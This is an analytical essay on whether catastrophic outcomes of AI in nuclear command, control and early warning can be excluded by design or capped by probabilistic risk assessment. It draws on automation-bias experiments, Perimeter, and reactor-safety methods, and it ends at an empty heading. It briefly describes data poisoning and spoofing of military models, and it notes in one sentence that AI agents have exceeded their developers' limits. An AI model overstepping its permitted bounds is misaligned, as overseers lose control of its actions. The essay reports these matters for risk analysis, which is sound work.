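# Can worst-case scenarios in AI-integrated weapons be ruled out? Reasoning about unlikely and unprecedented catastrophes

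## Where AI meets nuclear weapons, and what "ruling out" means

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of people, sensors, computers and links through which a state detects an attack, decides whether to use nuclear weapons and sends the order. The United States designed most of its present NC3 during the Cold War and is now replacing analogue parts with digital ones. Its armed forces, like those of Russia and China, are also adopting artificial intelligence (AI) for intelligence analysis, planning and targeting. An "AI-integrated weapons system" is any weapon, or any system that informs or directs a weapon's use, in which a learned model performs some of the functions. A learned model is software whose behaviour comes from training data instead of rules written by a programmer.

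Researchers disagree about the worst case, meaning the most harmful outcome that nobody has yet excluded. With nuclear weapons, that usually means a strike that no leader would have chosen with correct information. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and none has ever done so because of an AI system's output, so no one can calculate a rate from past disasters. Whether anyone can still rule out the worst case depends on how the chain from warning to launch works, what AI does in it, and what "ruling out" means.

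### From a warning to an order

*On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, follows the American chain through an imagined Russian first strike. It relies on unclassified documents because much of the detail is secret. Other nuclear powers have different arrangements.

The first sign of a missile attack would probably come from infrared satellites, which detect the heat of rocket motors. Large radars in Alaska, Greenland and northern England then search the polar flight paths for the missiles. American practice requires evidence from independent sources, a rule called dual phenomenology. Sunlight glinting off a cloud might cause a false alarm in an infrared sensor, but it should not affect a radar.

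If the indication stands, officers open a series of conferences over secure lines. At first they only assess the warning data. As the evidence strengthens, they convene a missile attack conference to coordinate the response among the president, the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the headquarters responsible for nuclear forces. Each conference follows a script so that nobody skips a verification step.

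In the United States, only the president can authorise nuclear use. A military aide stays close by with a briefcase of war plans and communications equipment. The president proves his identity with codes from a card and picks a prepared option, or one that STRATCOM has adapted to the crisis. The command centre in the Pentagon turns that choice into a short encrypted order and sends it by several routes at once, including very low radio frequencies that reach submerged submarines. Crews check the order against sealed codes, and two people must act together at critical steps. On most weapons, an electronic lock called a permissive action link also prevents arming until it receives the right code. Bombers can turn back after take-off, but nobody can recall or disable a land-based missile in flight.

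All of this has to happen within the warning time, which is perhaps 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental missile and may be only a few minutes for a submarine-launched, regional or hypersonic one.

Under what planners call the always/never rule, the chain must ensure that the weapons always work when the president orders their use and never work without that order. These two demands conflict. A government could make accidental launch far harder by storing warheads away from their missiles, but it might then have nothing left to fire after a surprise attack. The United States keeps secret whether it would launch on confirmed warning, after the first detonations, or only after riding out the attack. That choice matters because a false warning can cause a launch only if leaders are prepared to act before anything explodes.

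### What AI does in the chain so far

Automation in this field is decades old. In the 1950s the American air defence network used large computers to process radar data, and by the 1970s warning satellites were automatically picking missile plumes out of the background. *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Hruby and Miller, 2021) explains that learned models fail differently from such programs. A rules-based program breaks down when it meets a condition nobody wrote a rule for. A learned model infers patterns from data and gives probabilistic answers. It can fail abruptly in a situation its training did not cover, and engineers may be unable to reconstruct why.

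Officials have confirmed little about AI inside NC3. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then STRATCOM's commander, told the Senate that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", with a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, and that he saw opportunities to add it to the nuclear systems architecture. This was a statement of intent, and Hays noted that the United States has made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision nodes of NC3. However, Pentagon strategy aims to connect NC3 with a joint command network for all the services. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, pointed out that AI is central to that network's design, where it would sort and analyse incoming information for commanders.

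The visible development work is in early warning. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes present systems as semi-automated and reliant on human operators to interpret sensor data. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has since announced plans for technology that combines satellite, radar and other intelligence data to look for connections analysts might miss. These are projects and plans, and certification is an obstacle to using them in the nuclear chain. The Pentagon certifies its main warning satellites through a formal process meant to show that they will perform exactly as intended. Hays doubted that this process, which suits a closed system, would transfer easily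 to a large, mixed fleet of satellites with AI merging their data. He left open how much weight a president should give a warning from uncertified sensors.

Evidence from outside government suggests that AI is already used in cyber defence for NC3. Scharre and Depp (2026), two analysts of military AI, told the journal War on the Rocks that nuclear operations were "taking a back seat" in the Pentagon's AI work, but gave AI for NC3 cybersecurity as an example of continuing progress. Less than a year earlier, Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, had found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3. The accounts differ partly because of the time between them. Shanahan may also not have counted cyber defence as direct integration, since software that guards a network against intruders does not judge whether missiles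 are coming. Even so, his finding fits poorly with Cotton's testimony of that March, which he quoted. There is also disagreement among advocates of human control about whether to keep AI out of NC3. Chris McGuire, a former White House official who pressed for the American commitment on human control, argued in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that AI belongs throughout NC3, including early warning, and that the line should be drawn at the decision to use the weapons.

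Uses of AI in decision support and nuclear planning are still mostly proposals. Hays imagined tools that simulate an adversary's reactions during a crisis, suggest options that planners had overlooked, or estimate which forces and communication links survive an attack. His list is not an inventory of existing systems.

The strongest evidence of AI use concerns nuclear-adjacent systems, which are outside the launch chain but can affect a nuclear decision. Scharre and Depp reported that the Pentagon used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in its operations in Iran. Isabelle Williams went further in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), arguing that AI is already used for intelligence, cyber operations, targeting and decision support across the nuclear enterprise. But her examples come from the conventional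 wars in Ukraine and Iran, so they are better evidence about adjacent systems than about NC3 itself.

One such case nearly led to a confrontation between nuclear powers, if the press account is right. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) described for CNN a report that circulated in the American military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran, and wrongly placed components of a nuclear weapons programme aboard a Chinese ship in the Middle East. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, a summary of the CNN story, an analyst at a special operations command had a chatbot examine open-source material together with secret signals intelligence, and the chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, which officials took for ordinary intelligence.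 Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when a closer reading exposed the mistake. The account rests on four unnamed sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN. Nobody in it came close to ordering a nuclear strike. But the second use of AI made the error look like routine work, and Shanahan had warned of decision-makers being unaware that AI was shaping their picture of events in this way.

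### Four worst cases

One danger is that operators believe a false warning. Suppose a model merges satellite and radar data and labels something harmless as a missile. Today the two kinds of sensor check each other. If one model processes both streams, that check weakens, because a single flaw in the model can distort both readings in the same way. Operators may then accept output they should have questioned, a tendency known as automation bias. Shanahan thought this danger greatest under the time pressure and stress of a crisis. Hruby and Miller noted that engineers have recordings of real missile launches to train a model on but few of early-warning failures, so they would have to simulate the events that matter most. The same technology could also make believed false warnings rarer. Agahi suggested that it might recognise a faulty sensor, and Hays suggested that clearer data would leave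 more time to confer.

A state might deliberately let a machine order a nuclear launch, so that retaliation follows even if an attack kills its leaders. The Soviet Union built its Perimeter system, also called Dead Hand, for this purpose, though by most accounts it left the last step to a small crew in a bunker. Hruby and Miller judged automated retaliation with AI to be highly risky and advised states to avoid it. Authority could also shift without anyone intending it. Among his medium-level risks, Hays listed software that reroutes communications during a crisis and happens to bypass key decision-makers.

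Automated systems could escalate a conventional clash into a nuclear one even if AI had no role in the nuclear chain. Hays observed that American satellites the Pentagon certified for nuclear orders carry mostly conventional traffic in practice. An adversary whose software picks targets at speed might strike one to disrupt a conventional campaign, and Washington might mistake the loss for the start of a nuclear attack. Shanahan raised a slower version, in which AI allows one side to reliably locate the other's submarines and mobile missile launchers. The other side could then lose confidence that its forces would survive a first strike, and would have more reason to fire early.

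An adversary can deliberately deceive the AI. An attacker can corrupt the training data so that the model learns a mistake (data poisoning), or craft an input that the finished model misreads (spoofing). In image recognition, the change can be too small for a person to notice. Forgeries can also deceive the people around the machine. Shanahan gave the example of fabricated audio or video of a leader making a statement in a crisis. Eurasia Review's *USSTRATCOM Commander* reported that Admiral Richard Correll, Cotton's successor at STRATCOM, spoke in August 2026 of deepfakes and AI-augmented influence campaigns aimed at decision-making. He also warned that adversaries' use of AI in cyberattacks and targeting could shorten the time for decisions. Unlike an accident, deception involves an adversary who chooses the moment and looks for the weakness, so a low error rate on ordinary inputs is a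 poor guide to performance under attack.

The cases can overlap, as when a deception produces the false warning, but they need separate treatment because a measure against one may have no effect on another. For example, a ban on machine launch would not stop a president from giving the order himself after a false warning.

### Conceivable, possible, probable

An event is conceivable if a person can imagine or describe it without obvious contradiction. In the 1983 film *WarGames*, a military computer tries to fire the American arsenal by itself. Audiences follow the plot easily, which shows only that the event is conceivable.

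A scenario is possible if it is compatible with the laws of nature and with how people have built and run the system. Whether a computer could fire the arsenal alone therefore depends on the wiring, keys and codes. If CNN's sources are right, an AI-assisted falsehood has already put military aircraft in the air, so that scenario is possible.

Calling an event probable or improbable requires a figure, or at least a comparison, and a time period. Suppose a satellite raises a false track on one day in 100, and so does a radar. If the faults are independent, both occur on the same day once in 10,000 days, or about once in 27 years. If a shared model causes both, they could coincide as often as one day in 100. A double false alarm is possible in either case, but it could be 100 times more likely in the second, and only knowledge of the particular system can settle which figure is closer to the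 truth.

"Ruled out" has two senses, and much of the argument over AI and nuclear weapons fails to distinguish them. In the strict sense, ruling out an event means showing that it is impossible. If a missile can launch only after two people turn mechanical keys, and no software can move the keys, then software alone cannot launch it. False information could still lead the two people to turn their keys. In the weaker sense, ruling out an event means showing that its probability is below a stated limit, such as one in a million per year (an invented figure), even though it could still happen at any time.

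A yearly limit also adds up over time. If the probability in each year is *p* and the years are independent, the chance of at least one occurrence in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in a thousand, again an invented value, the chance over fifty years is about 4.9 per cent. If *p* is one in a million, it is about one in 20,000. Hays described the tolerance for risk in nuclear governance as effectively zero, a standard that officials set for themselves. Meeting it would require either a proof of impossibility or a limit so low that people agree to treat it as zero, and these need different evidence.

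Any limit presupposes that someone can know the probability at least roughly. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the American economist Frank Knight questioned how often that is so. He used "risk" for cases in which the probabilities are known, either from the structure of the situation or from long records, and "uncertainty" for the rest. A champagne maker cannot tell which bottles will burst, but he knows from experience roughly what share will, and he can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory has no such record of similar cases, so he has to form a judgement and then judge how good it is.

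NC3 involves both risk and uncertainty in Knight's sense. The failure of a radar component is a risk, because technicians have maintenance logs for many similar parts. How a learned model would handle warning data in the first hour of a war between nuclear powers is uncertain, because nobody has a record of such an hour. Later theorists of subjective probability, such as Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, denied that this distinction is fundamental. They argued that a person who chooses consistently acts as if every event had a probability, so a probability can always be assigned. That may be right about one person's choices, but it does not help much when two well-informed people arrive at probabilities a hundredfold apart and neither has the evidence to correct the other.

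Some people argue that good engineering and a firm rule of human control can eliminate the worst case. Risk analysts hold instead that its probability can be estimated step by step and kept below an agreed limit. Sceptics of these estimates reply that no feasible amount of testing or experience could show that the probability is low enough, given the stakes. Advocates of precaution conclude that when a catastrophe is possible and its probability is unknown, decisions should be based on the worst case. Their opponents answer that such a rule can forbid almost anything, including AI that might prevent a false alarm, and that decisions should weigh likelihoods and benefits even when the estimates are poor.

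## The view that the worst case can be designed out

The claim that good design can exclude the worst case is strongest for a launch that a machine orders by itself. Such a launch requires a chain of software, wires and commands connecting a model's output to a missile. If every such chain includes a step that only a person can perform, like turning mechanical keys, the model's output alone cannot fire the missile.

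Defenders of this view feel no need to estimate a probability. Let *a* be the probability that a model produces a dangerous output, and *b* the probability that such an output sets off a launch without any person's help. The probability of a machine-ordered launch is *a* × *b*, which is zero if *b* is zero, whatever the value of *a*. This is a great advantage because nobody knows *a* for a learned model in a nuclear crisis, and AI agents have already gone beyond the limits their developers set. An inspector who traces the wiring and finds no connection between the model and the launch system can disregard both problems.

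The argument works only if *b* is exactly zero. If a forgotten maintenance link makes *b* small but not zero, the result depends on *a* again, and the defender must estimate two poorly known numbers. Exclusion by design is also less durable than exclusion by a law of nature, because the next modernisation programme can connect systems that an earlier one kept separate.

### Keys, codes and safety limits

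Weapon designers reasoned this way long before anyone proposed using AI. Most safeguards that serve the "never" half of the always/never rule require something an accident or a lone wrongdoer cannot supply. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons stationed in Europe, so that anyone who seized one would still need the code. The two-person rule guards against a single disturbed or corrupt officer.

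Engineers also place barriers called strong links between the power supply and the detonators in many American warheads. A strong link closes only when it receives a signal with a specific pattern, which lightning or a short circuit is extremely unlikely to produce. Nearby parts called weak links fail early in a fire, disabling the firing circuit before the heat can destroy the strong link.

Even these devices do not strictly rule out an accident, and American safety standards do not require them to. The Walske criteria, issued in 1968 by the Pentagon official Carl Walske, set upper limits on the probability that a warhead will detonate by accident. The limit is much lower for ordinary storage and handling than for a crash or a fire. A companion standard, one-point safety, requires that the chance of more than a trivial nuclear yield be extremely small if a bullet or a fall sets off the conventional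 explosive at a single point. Both standards apply only to the warhead. They do not limit the chance that a president orders a strike by mistake, which is covered by estimates of the risk of accidental launch.

Proving that no path exists is harder for the whole of NC3 than for one warhead. In *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons*, Avin and Amadae (2019) restated always/never as a computer security policy under which authorised people can always detect a threat and respond to it, and unauthorised people can never launch. They measured each safeguard by how much harder it makes an attack. Two-person arming forces an attacker to recruit two insiders instead of one, and an air gap, which physically separates a system from every network, forces the attacker to get into the building. In narrow fields such as encryption, designers can make an attack so difficult that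 it is hopeless. Avin and Amadae thought that nobody could yet guarantee this for the whole of NC3, because the system extends to relay satellites, the simulators that planners use to test strategies, and even the news networks that officials follow.

The analysts conceded that it is hard to trace a route from one of these outlying systems to an unauthorised launch. This gives some support to defenders of the design argument, since routes that analysts struggle to find are probably few. But it does not show that there are none, and a well-funded attacker may search for longer than the analysts did. Learned models make the search harder, because engineers can prove that certain pieces of conventional code are free of certain faults but cannot examine learned behaviour as closely. The design argument is therefore most convincing when the barrier itself is simple and contains no learned model.

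### What governments have promised

A barrier of this kind lasts only as long as a government wants it, so advocates have sought public commitments. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the American government, recommended that states affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. McGuire told ChinaTalk that when he proposed such a statement at the White House that year, Pentagon officials found it odd and wondered why anyone would let AI make the decision. The promise seems to have required little sacrifice from them, since nobody was asking to give AI that authority.

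In August 2022, France, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly made the commitment in a paper for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). On 16 November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In the same ChinaTalk discussion, Pranay Vaddi, who had worked on arms control at the White House, declined to call this an agreement. The two governments had put the same sentence in their separate accounts of a meeting, which he still considered a success by the standards of US-Chinese arms control diplomacy.

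The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a fact sheet last reviewed in July 2026, collects the positions of seven nuclear-armed states, but not those of Israel or North Korea.

| State | Statement | What people are to control |
|---|---|---|
| United States | National report to the NPT conference, May 2026 | Informing and executing the president's decisions to begin or end nuclear use |
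| United Kingdom | Defence AI strategy, June 2022, and the joint paper | Its nuclear weapons "at all times", and all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on their use |
| France | National report to the NPT conference, 2026, citing the joint paper | All actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use |
| China | Arms control white paper, November 2025 | All relevant weapons systems, with humans ultimately responsible |
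| Russia | National report to the NPT conference, 2026 | Human judgement has a "decisive role" in the nuclear field |
| India | Statement to the Conference on Disarmament, February 2026 | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons |
| Pakistan | Submission to the United Nations on military AI | Decisions on nuclear use; it urges all nuclear states to endorse this |

The word "informing" makes the Western commitments the broadest. Taken literally, it covers early warning and intelligence, because a missile warning is critical to informing a president. Yet an officer who approves a machine's report without examining it would arguably satisfy the commitment. The US Congress used narrower wording in its defence act for fiscal year 2025, which requires human action in executing the president's decisions but does not cover how he reaches them. The sentence Biden and Xi shared is also narrower, covering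 only the decision itself.

"In the loop" is no more precise. The Pentagon's 2012 definition applies to weapons that need an operator to select and authorise each target. An operator "on the loop" can stop an automated attack but does not have to approve it first. Neither definition limits how much of a president's information a machine may prepare.

Russia's position is the hardest to classify. In December 2024 it told the United Nations that human control over weapons with AI was an important constraint, but it opposed including phrases such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements because international law does not define them. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) judged that Russia had made no pledge comparable to those of the other four NPT nuclear powers. Russia's report to the 2026 conference partly resembles such a pledge, although it reads more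 as a description of current practice than as a commitment.

The national reports to that conference restated principles, and the work of applying them has yet to begin. As of July 2026, the Arms Control Association knew of no active discussions among the major nuclear-armed states on how to put human control into practice or enforce it. Those states had also not agreed on any limits for AI tools in nuclear operations.

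### What a human decision leaves open

Meanwhile, the permitted uses of AI are growing. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), Daryl Kimball, the association's director, quoted STRATCOM's commander as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission, where they help interpret vast streams of data. A year earlier, the commander's predecessor had said that STRATCOM would use AI in this way. Neither statement conflicts with the American commitment as officials interpret it, because a person still gives the order.

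The person who must decide can bring about the other worst cases, as when a president believes a false warning. Wellerstein (2020) observed that in practically every nuclear-armed state, a single head of state has the authority to order nuclear use. The human in the loop may therefore be one frightened person with a few minutes to decide. Escalation can also happen without any fault in the launch chain, since a leader may receive a correct report that a satellite carrying nuclear orders has been lost and misread what the loss means. Deception is aimed at the decision-maker or their advisers, and requiring a person to decide does not make that person harder to fool.

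In her article for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Williams doubted that anyone could define meaningful control when leaders depend on AI-generated assessments, or when events move too fast for them to do otherwise. Kimball extended the concern to war plans. A president picks from options that others have prepared, so a machine that influences the options also influences the choice.

The design view therefore depends on people catching a machine's mistakes, and psychologists have reason to doubt that they reliably will. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested this with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Respondents had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which some of the aircraft's features were hidden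 and they had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most of these rounds, an adviser then made a recommendation, and respondents could keep or change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether they called the adviser an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether they described it as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether its advice was right.

They changed it in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated chance of a change was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpreted this pattern as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people who know a little about a subject to overrate their understanding of it.

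These percentages include people who gave up a wrong answer on good advice, so they are not error rates. The average respondent had got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, hardly better than guessing, so deferring to the adviser was sensible for many of them. The experiment is good evidence that knowledge of AI affects how readily people defer to it, but it does not show how often they accept its mistakes.

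A later experiment, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), came closer to answering that by giving the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. It compared them with 702 respondents from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To isolate automation bias, the researchers counted how often someone switched to a wrong answer because the AI recommended it, using only the easier rounds, in which respondents could check the advice by eye. The public sample did so in 9 per cent of 1,592 trials.

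The cadets were less prone to this error, and they changed their answers, for better or worse, only a little over half as often as the public. They switched in 8.5 per cent of cases when the experimenters described the adviser as well tested and in 4.6 per cent when they described it as still in testing, while the description made almost no difference to the public sample. Kahn and colleagues suggested that military education and familiarity with AI explain the cadets' better judgement, but admitted that they could not prove it. The cadets were also better at the task. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, against 52 per cent for the public, and Horowitz and Kahn had already found that people who do well in practice are less likely to switch.

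The results are only partly reassuring for nuclear warning. Builders would give an early-warning system the best test record they could, and officers who trust well-tested advice would tend to believe the system even when it was wrong. Kahn and colleagues cited a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more errors of this kind when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. However, looking at a picture of an aircraft for a few seconds is a poor model of a missile attack conference, where several officers compare independent sources and follow a script.

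Both relying on automated systems and overriding them have contributed to fatal military errors. In 2003, American Patriot air defence batteries were involved in two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attributed the accidents partly to a faulty automated identification and partly to an established practice of relying on the automatic settings. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. In both cases, people took part in the decision to fire.

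### When a state wants automation

The Soviet Union automated part of the launch process in Perimeter, its system for retaliating after the loss of its leaders. As Schwartz and Horowitz described it, someone first had to activate the system. Radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors then monitored Soviet territory for a nuclear explosion. If they detected one, the system checked its communications link to the leadership. If the link was down, that counted as evidence that the leaders were dead, and the authority to launch passed to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker.

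Perimeter would arguably comply with a rule that a person decides on nuclear use, because that officer still had to act. But automatic checks determined when he received the authority, and he could have done little to verify them from a bunker with no line to Moscow. A commitment that covers only the final act would allow this arrangement. Perimeter may still be in service in some form.

Two American analysts, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, have called for an American equivalent of Perimeter, arguing that hypersonic and stealthy weapons leave too little time to respond to an attack. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that every nuclear power would respect a ban on automated launch, and think automation might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground to their rivals.

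Those motives are defensive, but Schwartz and Horowitz warned of an offensive one in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026). A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite destruction in return. A leader who gives the decision to a computer makes the threat more believable, because the computer doesn't take the consequences into account unless someone has programmed it to. Strategists compare this to throwing the steering wheel out of the window in a game of chicken.

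They tested the idea on British citizens and Members of Parliament (MPs) with a scenario set in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, and Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets if the alliance uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops there. In one version, Putin keeps control of the decision to launch. In the other, he announces that AI will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect the NATO attack, and British and American intelligence confirm that the system is on.

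The first study, in September 2023, assigned each of 800 citizens to read one version of the threat. Those who read about the automated threat put the chance of Russian nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher on average than those who read about the ordinary one, and the chance of an accidental launch over 13 points higher. Twenty per cent of them strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, against 10.9 per cent for the ordinary threat. Contrary to the paper's prediction, automation did not make respondents significantly more supportive of military spending or more hostile to nuclear disarmament, so the threat did Russia little extra political harm.

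The original text stressed that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. A second study, with about 1,060 citizens in February 2024, left that sentence out. Automation still made the threat more credible, but its effect on willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

The third study, in October 2024, presented both versions to 117 MPs in random order. Automation made them about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line. They put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent in either case, and automation did not raise their estimate of the risk of an accident. Schwartz and Horowitz suggested that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimate when a machine was involved and preferred to be safe. Alternatively, an unprecedented automated threat may have given them an excuse to back down that they could defend to voters.

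The inconsistency matters because automated threats were supposed to work by being more credible. The paper concludes from the MPs' answers on credibility that the incentive to automate is somewhat limited. Respondents could also be certain that the system existed and was switched on, whereas a real state would have to persuade its enemy of both. The experiments measured how the targets of a threat might react, but a leader making the threat would still have to accept the loss of personal control and the risk of error. Even so, the experiments give a plausible reason why a government might one day remove the barrier on purpose, which a lock cannot prevent when the government itself controls it.

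### Narrower paths and how to check them

Defenders of the design view can accept most of this and still argue that closing one path is worthwhile. Suppose machine-ordered launch, false warning, escalation and deception each add a one in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year (invented figures that ignore overlap). Excluding machine-ordered launch reduces the total from four in 10,000 to three. It also removes the path that gives people the least time to notice a mistake. Schwartz and Horowitz recalled the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading erased about a trillion dollars of stock market value within minutes. The market recovered, but a city would not recover from a nuclear strike.

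This gain is real provided that the other paths do not become more likely. If a government relies on the human in the loop and becomes less careful about AI in early warning, the chance of a false warning could double, which would return the total to four in 10,000. McGuire's position, which allows AI throughout NC3 but not in the decision to launch, depends on better detection reducing the number of false alarms instead. That may happen, but keeping AI out of the launch decision does not guarantee it, and the evidence would have to come from the warning systems.

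Other states also need a way to know that the line exists. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that cooperative security agreements must turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. Vaddi explained that this is difficult because it requires understanding how each military is integrating AI, which governments keep secret. An inspector could in principle confirm that a circuit has a physical break that only a key can close, but no inspection could establish that human judgement plays a decisive role. Letting a rival state examine launch circuits would also show it where to attack them.

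Fail-safe reviews avoid that problem because a state carries them out on its own systems. They are comprehensive, independent and periodic examinations of how well nuclear and related systems resist accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Williams wants every nuclear-armed state to conduct them with AI in mind. She warned that AI may undermine earlier reviews' assumptions that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement is central to decisions, and that engineers can adequately test a technology before using it. A review that examined only the wiring diagram would miss the analyst who asks a chatbot about a ship's cargo. Foreign governments, however, have to take a national review's findings on trust.

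Reviewers could also examine the human part of the system. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, calls on states to train personnel to reduce automation bias. According to research cited by Kahn and colleagues, the most effective measures make users verify a machine's output independently, while simplistic explanations of the output can increase misplaced trust. An armed force could test its training by planting false recommendations in exercises and counting how often officers accept them, much as the West Point experiment did. This would give an error rate for the people who assess warnings and brief the president, but an error rate for the president would be much harder to obtain.

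## The view that the probability can be estimated and capped

A promise of human control specifies who orders a launch, but not how often that person will do so by mistake. In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) proposed that nuclear-armed states agree on the highest acceptable probability of an accidental launch, for example one in 10,000,000 per year, and that each state show that its own systems stay below it. "Accidental" includes a launch that leaders order because of false information. Such a limit would rule out the worst case only in the weaker sense of keeping its probability low.

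Saltini and Pan want states to keep human control, but they think it does little by itself. Like other critics of that promise, they point out that the person in the loop may believe false information from an AI system. They add that the person may also trust the system too little and hesitate over a correct warning when minutes matter.

Saltini and Pan said that promises to keep a human in the loop create a false sense of security. Their main objection is that a rule about who decides has no known relation to the probability of an accident. Two states could both keep that promise while one was a thousand times more likely than the other to launch by mistake.

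### A method from nuclear power

The proposal comes from the regulation of civil nuclear reactors. According to Saltini and Pan, American regulators at first required reactors to have several redundant safeguards against certain foreseen accidents, but did not require anyone to estimate how likely each accident was. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 instead traced the sequences of failures that could release radioactivity and estimated how often each would occur, a method called probabilistic risk assessment. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, investigators recommended that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission use this method more widely.

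Analysts use two kinds of diagram to estimate the probability of an accident. An event tree starts with one fault and follows it forward through each safeguard, which may stop it or fail. A fault tree starts with the accident and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Analysts multiply the probabilities of failures that must all happen to cause the accident, and add the probabilities of rare causes when any one of them is enough.

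By 1986 the commission had a benchmark that a large release of radioactive material should occur on average less than once in 1,000,000 years of a reactor's operation. A benchmark for results leaves the design to the builder. The commission illustrates this with a rule that a skydiver's parachute must open above 5,000 feet, which can be met with either a ripcord or an automatic device.

Saltini and Pan think this approach suits AI because states will use AI in different ways and the models change faster than any list of forbidden designs could be updated. They suggest that states first agree that AI in nuclear command should not increase the risk of nuclear use, and then derive numerical limits from that general goal.

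The comparison with reactors has weaknesses, some of which Saltini and Pan acknowledged. Probabilistic risk assessment is poorly suited to modelling human behaviour, organisations and safety culture. The commission therefore kept some prescriptive rules and still requires layers of redundant safeguards, a principle known as defence in depth. Human behaviour matters even more in NC3, where the last safeguards are officers and a head of state. A reactor operator also has to convince an outside regulator, and no such body exists for nuclear weapons.

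### Following one false report

Saltini and Pan sketched an event tree for an AI system that reports a threat where there is none. They gave no probabilities, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose the system produces one such report a year. Redundant sensors fail to correct it with probability 0.01. Operators who check the source data then miss the error with probability 0.01, and leaders who receive the report act on it with probability 0.01. The expected frequency of a mistaken launch is

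1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001 per year,

or one in 1,000,000. Three safeguards that each work 99 times in 100 exceed the proposed limit by a factor of ten.

This multiplication is correct only if each figure is the probability that a safeguard fails *after the earlier ones have already failed*. Suppose the operators' screens draw on the same data feed as the sensors' automatic check. The operators may still catch 99 errors in 100 overall. But the errors that get past the sensors are the ones that look right in that feed, and the operators might miss 30 in 100 of those. The frequency becomes

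1 × 0.01 × 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.00003 per year,

or three in 100,000, which is 300 times the limit. A test of the operators on a random sample of errors would not reveal the problem. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, because one shared weakness defeats several safeguards. If the leaders' briefing also came from the same feed, and they acted on half of the false reports that reached them, the result would be 0.0015 per year, or about once in 670 years.

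The limit also applies to the combined probability for all starting faults. If 20 faults contributed equally, each would have to stay below one in 200 million per year. An analyst who forgets a starting fault in effect gives it a probability of zero.

The harder problem is finding real numbers for the tree. No one has a record of completed accidents, but there may be records of the early stages. Martin Hellman illustrated this with the supersonic airliner Concorde in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a book chapter written around 2021. Before July 2000, no passenger had died in a Concorde crash. Then a tyre burst on the runway and ruptured a fuel tank, the fuel caught fire, and the aircraft crashed. Concorde tyres had already been failing at ten to a hundred times the rate on slower airliners, and more than a tenth of those failures had pierced a tank. Analysts could have used data from other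 aircraft to estimate how likely a leak was to cause a fire, and a fire to cause a crash.

Crises and false alarms are the early stages of a nuclear accident, and some are on record. For the last stages, Hellman suggested using war games and cases in which deterrence failed before nuclear weapons existed, such as the outbreak of the First World War. These are much poorer substitutes than a fire on another airliner, because players in a war game know that nobody will die, and leaders in 1914 had weeks to decide.

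### What the published estimates rest on

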